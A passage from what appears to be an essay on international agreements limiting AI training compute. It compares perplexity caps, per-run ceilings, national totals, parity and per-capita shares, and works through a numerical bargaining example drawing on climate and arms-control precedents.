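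Pachocki's limit would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gives the correct word a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so developers would agree not to go below a certain value.

A perplexity limit would give developers the same cap on how well their models predict text, rather than on how much compute they use. If one developer's algorithms were ten times as efficient as another's, the more efficient developer could build the better model under a compute ceiling. A perplexity limit would make both stop at the same quality of prediction, and the less efficient developer could use ten times as much compute to reach it. Perplexity also depends on the test text, so developers would first have to agree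 on that text and prevent anyone from training on it.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would instead limit the fraction of a company's compute used to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, the fraction falls from 66 to 20 per cent. Like the flat percentage cut proposed at Kyoto, this would let a company with ten times as much compute as a rival keep that advantage.

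This limit would also loosen as companies bought more chips. Once a company had 3.3 times as much compute, 20 per cent of it would equal 66 per cent of the original amount. Verification is difficult too. Dean and Larsen think companies could manipulate basic usage logs, but that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump in September. The accord is voluntary and relies on self-regulation, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Lifland and colleagues argue that rules for American companies alone would also slow their Chinese competitors, because the models they could copy or steal would be less advanced. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest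 Chinese company caught up. If they are right, the United States can't slow AI for long without an agreement with China.

### Five rules that states could call equal

These proposals and the precedents from climate and arms control suggest five ways to treat states equally. Governments have said very little about any of them, so the likely backers in the table are inferences based on which states would gain most or lose least.

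| Rule | Unit | Closest precedent | Likely backers | Can others check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ceiling per training run | FLOP used to train one model | The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold | States without leading AI developers; states that fear falling further behind | Partly, if inspectors can find large clusters and monitor their use |
| Same total for every state | Chips, or FLOP per year, per state | The AI Diffusion Rule's cap for most countries | Small, rich states that plan large data centres | Only with a full count of chips and a rule for assigning them to states |
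| Parity between the United States and China | Chips, or FLOP per year, for each of the two | SALT II and New START | China, while it has less compute | As above, though only two states need to satisfy each other |
| Same percentage cut | Reduction from a base year | The flat rate proposed at Kyoto | States with the most chips, above all the United States | Only with a reliable count for the base year as well as later years |
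| Equal per-capita shares | Chips, or FLOP per year, per inhabitant | Contraction and Convergence | Populous states with little compute, such as India | As for national totals; population is the easy part |

The rules based on national totals or percentage cuts require states to decide which country's total each chip counts towards. Suppose a company from Singapore owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer. The chips would count towards Malaysia's total by location, Singapore's by ownership and China's by use. This question already concerns the United States, whose new licensing rule is expected to cover foreign data centres with the capacity of about 750 H100s or more if they can serve companies from China or other restricted countries, UA.News reports.

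A limit on the size of each training run largely avoids the problem, because a run over the limit breaks the rule wherever it takes place and whoever pays for it. States would still need to define what counts as a single run, or developers could split a large one into stages and claim that each was under the limit.

For the United States and China, a ceiling per run is probably the most conspicuous of the five rules. It has the same form as the commitment on military decisions that Bessent described, in which both sides accept an identical rule and neither accepts a lower number. Parity in total compute would become a strong candidate if they began negotiating over totals, since there are only two countries and both know the precedent of Soviet–American arms control. But parity would end the American lead in computing power, which the US government is trying to protect with export controls.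 Equal per-capita shares would give China about four times as much compute as the United States, and neither country has an evident reason to expect the other to propose them.

This judgement rests mainly on one unwritten promise, which required both governments to give up little. A low ceiling on training would require them to give up a great deal, and the United States currently opposes any international limit. Agreeing to "the same ceiling for everyone" would also leave the level of the ceiling undecided, so a government could accept the principle and still insist on a ceiling high enough to permit every training run it had planned.

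## A per-capita compute proposal tested with numbers

An invented example can show how states might respond to a proposal to divide training compute by population. Suppose four parties freeze the world total at its current level, called 100 units a year here. A uses 60 units and has 4 per cent of the world's people, B uses 20 and has 17 per cent, C uses 2 and has 18 per cent, and D uses 18 and has 61 per cent. The population shares are roughly those of the United States, China, India and everyone else.

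The compute figures are made up, though a large lead for one party is realistic. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

### Who would sign

Under an agreement, each unit a party uses is worth 1 to it. Without an agreement, the parties race each other and each unit is worth 1 − *r*, where *r* is the loss per unit they expect from unrestrained competition. If *r* is 0.5, A's 60 units are worth 60 × 0.5 = 30 without a deal, so it won't sign for less. B needs at least 10, C at least 1 and D at least 9. These minimums add up to 50 of the 100 units, so a bargaining range exists.

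Suppose also that every party lacks the chips, electricity and engineers to use more units than it does now. A party with spare units then gets nothing from them unless it can sell them. The table shows what each party gets.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, *r* = 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 50 |
| Grandfathering | 60 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 100 |
| Equal per-party shares, no trade | 25 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 65 |
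| Equal per-capita shares, no trade | 4 | 17 | 2 | 18 | 41 |
| Equal per-capita shares, spare units sold at 0.25 | 46 | 19.25 | 6 | 28.75 | 100 |
| Equal per-capita shares, spare units sold at 0.5 | 32 | 18.5 | 10 | 39.5 | 100 |

Without trade, A refuses both kinds of equality. It accepts parity only if 60(1 − *r*) is 25 or less, which requires *r* to be at least about 0.58. For per-capita shares, *r* must be at least about 0.93, so A would have to expect a race to destroy nearly everything it gains from compute. If A used 75 units instead of 60, these thresholds would rise to 0.67 and 0.95.

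Per-capita shares without trade also leave 59 units idle. The four parties together get 41, less than the 50 they would get with no agreement, so no payments among them could make everyone better off. Parity does better partly because the example counts most of the world's countries as one party. If each of the 193 United Nations members got an equal share, A would get about half a unit.

### Selling the spare units

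Suppose instead that the parties can trade. Under per-capita shares, C has 16 spare units and D has 43, while A wants 56 more and B wants 3. At a price of *p* per unit, A ends up with 60 − 56*p*, which is at least 30 if the price is no more than about 0.54. The other three also prefer any price in this range to no deal.

A's result can also be written as (1 − *p*) × 60 + *p* × 4. A gets 60 at a price of zero, as under grandfathering, and 4 at a price of 1, as under per-capita shares without trade. The same formula works for the other parties with their own figures, so the price has the same effect as the weight on population in Contraction and Convergence. At a price of 0.05, A gives up less than 3 units' worth of value, even though the treaty still gives every person an equal share.

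In this example, sellers have exactly 59 units to sell and buyers want exactly 59, so any price between 0 and 1 balances supply and demand, and the market won't settle on one. A would lose by signing if the price then rose above 0.54, so it would want a maximum price in the treaty. In a real market, buyers would value some units more than others, which would narrow the range of possible prices. But D would hold most of the spare units and could push up the price by keeping some back.

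The parties could instead vote on the price. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations* recommends a vote to set the payments that accompany a common carbon price. Each country names the level of generosity it prefers, and the group adopts the median. In the compute example, A and B would name a price of zero because they are buyers. C and D would name 0.54 if they knew A's limit. The median of four votes is the average of the middle two, so the price would be 0.27.

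The climate proposal relies on countries naming moderate figures, because an extreme result would drive others away. That gives C and D a reason for restraint, but it gives A none, because C and D do better with an agreement than without one even if they get nothing for their spare units.

### Choosing the unit and the data

Anyone who wants these parties to agree should first choose a measure of compute they can all check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as possible measures. For national shares, the capacity of a country's chips is a better measure than the FLOP the country uses for training, because inspectors can count chips, but to measure training they must also find out what the chips are doing.

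The unit also affects how unequal the present division looks. A uses 30 times as much compute as C, but 135 times as much per person. An advocate of per-capita shares should therefore give per-person figures before A makes percentage cuts the usual way of describing each party's effort.

If national shares look hopeless, the proposer could turn to a common ceiling on each training run, but advocates of such a ceiling disagree about its level. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which specify a level of training compute to ban. The level is 10²⁴ FLOP in one proposal, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two, so the highest is a thousand times the lowest.

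A per-capita proposal needs data only on population and current compute use. Figures on income, electricity or research spending would each suggest a different formula, and an opponent may introduce them for that reason, as Schelling pointed out.

Evidence about the dangers of a race, by contrast, can change what A will accept. If A's estimate of *r* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its minimum falls from 30 to 24. Parity is then acceptable, and the highest price A will pay under per-capita shares rises from 0.54 to 0.64. But A has a reason to understate *r* in public and D has a reason to overstate it, so an estimate from experts both respect would probably be more useful than one from either side.

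### When to add trade

A proposer who insists on per-capita shares almost has to include trade, because A won't sign without it. But trade brings the 59 idle units back into use. Someone who wants less training than the freeze allows should ask for a lower total instead of hoping that poor countries leave their shares unused.

Trade also leaves A with 60 per cent of the compute. C and D get money, but they might prefer one of the other benefits that Dennis and colleagues describe, such as chips or access to A's models.

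Payment in kind can also make it easier to back down. Schelling notes that a union committed to a wage figure can accept fringe benefits that nobody can convert exactly into wages. Similarly, if D has publicly demanded a price of 0.5, it could accept 0.3 plus access to models without clearly giving in.

### Equality as an opening or a final position

Full per-capita equality can be a useful opening position even though A will never accept it. The most A would pay is 0.54. Suppose A opens with a price of zero. If D opens with 1, the midpoint is 0.5, just within A's limit. If D instead opens with 0.54, the midpoint is only 0.27.

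Schuessler and van der Rijt make a similar point about inspections under the nuclear test-ban treaty. They suggest that if the United States and its allies had kept insisting on a third of the council's votes while their opponents wanted two thirds, a simple majority might have become the natural compromise, but they acknowledge that nobody can be sure.

In the same book, Jonas Brown and William Zartman warn that a party can split the difference more than once. If D offers 0.5, A can propose 0.25, the midpoint between 0.5 and zero. D then needs a reason to stop at 0.5. One is that 0.5 gives equal weight to population and past use, and no equally simple argument supports 0.25.

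Equality makes sense as a final position if it is exact and falls within the other side's range. If *r* is 0.6, someone proposing parity should hold firm at 25 units each rather than offer A 27, because a nearly equal division invites further demands. If *r* is 0.5, holding out for parity without trade results in no agreement.

Sudan's 2004 agreement on oil revenue shows that negotiators can settle on an equal split even when it is far from the midpoint between their demands. According to Brown and Zartman, southern rebels wanted 60 per cent of the revenue from southern wells for their region, while the government wanted 90 per cent for itself. The midpoint would have given the south 35 per cent, but the two sides agreed on 50. The rebels' military strength may have mattered as much as the appeal of an equal split.

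### Arguing from entitlement or from simplicity

D can argue that every person is owed an equal share of compute, or only that equal shares are the simplest rule available. It can make the same opening proposal either way, but the argument it chooses affects which concessions it can make later.

If D argues from entitlement, it can still compromise on price and timing. A homeowner can sell a house cheaply or wait for payment without denying that they owned it. D could therefore accept a price of 0.25 and still say that its people were entitled to 61 units. D would find it much harder to accept a treaty that gave A's citizens larger shares by right.

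This rigidity can help D because, as Schelling observes, a party that stakes a principle on one negotiation puts that principle at risk, which makes its refusal to concede more convincing. D could say that conceding on compute would weaken its claim to equal emissions. But it would then have to argue that people are owed equal shares of something companies have mostly produced, which is harder than defending equal shares of the atmosphere.

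If D argues from simplicity, it can switch to parity or a common ceiling when either has a better chance. But it can't easily defend small adjustments, since 58 units for D is no simpler than 61. It also has no good answer if A says that leaving everyone with what they have is simplest. Schelling cites a relief agency set up during the Second World War, whose members agreed to contribute 1 per cent of national product. He calls this the simplest formula conceivable, but notes that it was also the one the United States preferred.

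### Ratification and shifts in power

The argument from simplicity is usually easier for A's government to take to its legislature. At a price of 0.5, A pays 28 units' worth a year for compute it now uses without paying for permission. Legislators might accept this as the cost of a safer world but reject it as rent for using other people's property. The two arguments have the opposite effect in D, where a government that has told voters they own 61 units may struggle to ratify anything less.

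The treaty can avoid part of this problem by stating the numbers and letting each government explain them. A figure that neither side proposed may also help. Brown and Zartman describe a dispute over the rule of origin for cars in the North American Free Trade Agreement talks. Canada would go no higher than 60 per cent, and the United States asked for 65. The two countries settled on 62.5 because the Canadian government could not be seen to give in to the Americans.

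Power can shift after ratification. Suppose ten years later, without a treaty, A would use 40 units and D would use 38, while B and C would use the same as before. With *r* still at 0.5, A needs 20 and D needs 19. D would leave a treaty that held it to its old 18 units, but all four would accept parity. Per-capita shares without trade would still give A only 4 of the 20 units it needs.

A party that expects to grow stronger therefore has a reason to keep making a claim that has failed. It can do so by claiming an entitlement, which doesn't depend on what others will currently accept. Japanese naval officers who thought in 1921 that their country had a right to parity could make the same claim in 1934. A party that expects to grow weaker should be careful about calling the present division merely practical, because it may want to appeal to a principle once it has lost its power.

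### Pleading justice for a convenient rule

Suppose D's negotiator thinks equal shares are only convenient but says he believes justice requires them. He is lying about what he believes, even if justice does require them. A negotiator with mixed motives, who believes justice requires equal shares and also hopes to profit from them, says nothing false when he makes the moral case.

Schuessler and van der Rijt briefly consider whether a party should abandon a defensible moral position that it reached out of self-interest. They leave the question open, but note that one could judge the position on its merits alone. That seems right for the moral argument, which others can assess without knowing why anyone made it. But negotiators also use what the other side says to predict what it will do. A government that sincerely feels wronged is more likely to walk out, so a government that makes an insincere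 appeal to justice may mislead others about the least it would accept.

One defence is that diplomats expect this, and most of the climate negotiators surveyed in 2004 did think that self-interest was important in other countries' positions. But citizens also hear speeches about justice, and they have not agreed to this practice. If D's government persuades its people that A is robbing them, they may reject a compromise that would have made them better off.

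The negotiator can instead say honestly that many people think equal shares are fair, that the parties don't agree on a better principle, and that this rule is simple enough to end the dispute. Peter Singer's case for equal emissions openly combined moral and practical reasons in a similar way.

A convenient rule may also have a sincere moral argument in its favour. Schuessler and van der Rijt suggest that people who reasonably disagree about justice can reach a fair compromise by choosing a conspicuous figure that favours neither side's view. One of their examples is the 10 billion mark fund that Germany agreed to provide for people whom the Nazis had used as forced labour. No side's theory of justice implied that exact sum, so agreeing to it didn't require anyone to accept another side's theory.

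This argument supports a round sum better than it supports per-capita shares, because A would see those shares as D's view of justice. It also supports a price such as 0.5 better than per-capita shares, since that price gives equal weight to each side's preferred rule.

### When everyone calls the rule arbitrary

D may seem to weaken its own proposal by admitting that it chose equal shares for convenience. If D admits that equal shares are arbitrary, A can reply that another division would be just as good, and equal division may stop working as a focal point.

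Schelling explains why players might settle on an arbitrary proposal with the question "If not here, where?" In one of his games, two players had to choose the same letter to win anything, and one proposed R before the organiser stopped them talking. R was only the proposer's favourite, and both players knew there was nothing special about it. But if both wanted to avoid R, they would still have no obvious way to agree on another letter. Schelling adds that even rejecting R might only prove that the other player had heard the proposal.

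Experiments support him. In *The power of sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2019) gave players in a coordination game random signals that did not affect what they could earn. When the signals were public and easy to notice, players came to coordinate on them.

In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2005) studied a game like two drivers meeting at a junction, where each wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. Messages that pointed to one outcome made it more likely, even when players could see that the message had been chosen at random. In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, they held sanctions and legitimacy constant in two further experiments, and argue that a law can affect behaviour simply by making one outcome salient.

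A proposer's known self-interest may not matter much either. In Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), a third party with a stake in the result sent a public message to two players in a conflict. Aggressive messages led to more aggressive play, and the third party's incentives made little difference to how the players responded. But that third party was outside the conflict, while D would be one of the parties.

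These players also had little opportunity to promote a rival focal point. Treaty negotiators have years to do so, and they can use a rule's arbitrariness against it. For example, according to Brown and Zartman, the old three-mile limit on territorial waters came from a rule that a state controlled as much sea as its cannon could reach. By 1930 guns could fire much farther, but Britain still argued for three miles. Louisiana and Texas later used the same reasoning to claim 27 miles, the range of modern artillery.

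The three-mile limit lasted for decades after its rationale was gone, and broke down only when enough states wanted something else. The United States claimed the resources of its continental shelf in 1945, and several Middle Eastern states later claimed twelve miles of territorial sea. By 1960 states could no longer agree on three miles, although the United States by then wanted that limit back so that its submarines could move freely.

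States can therefore keep following a rule they call arbitrary, as long as they still prefer it to having no rule. But no state yet expects the others to settle on per-capita shares of compute. If D admits from the start that this rule is arbitrary, it must give A another reason to expect agreement on it, such as a respected mediator's support or a price that A is known to find acceptable.
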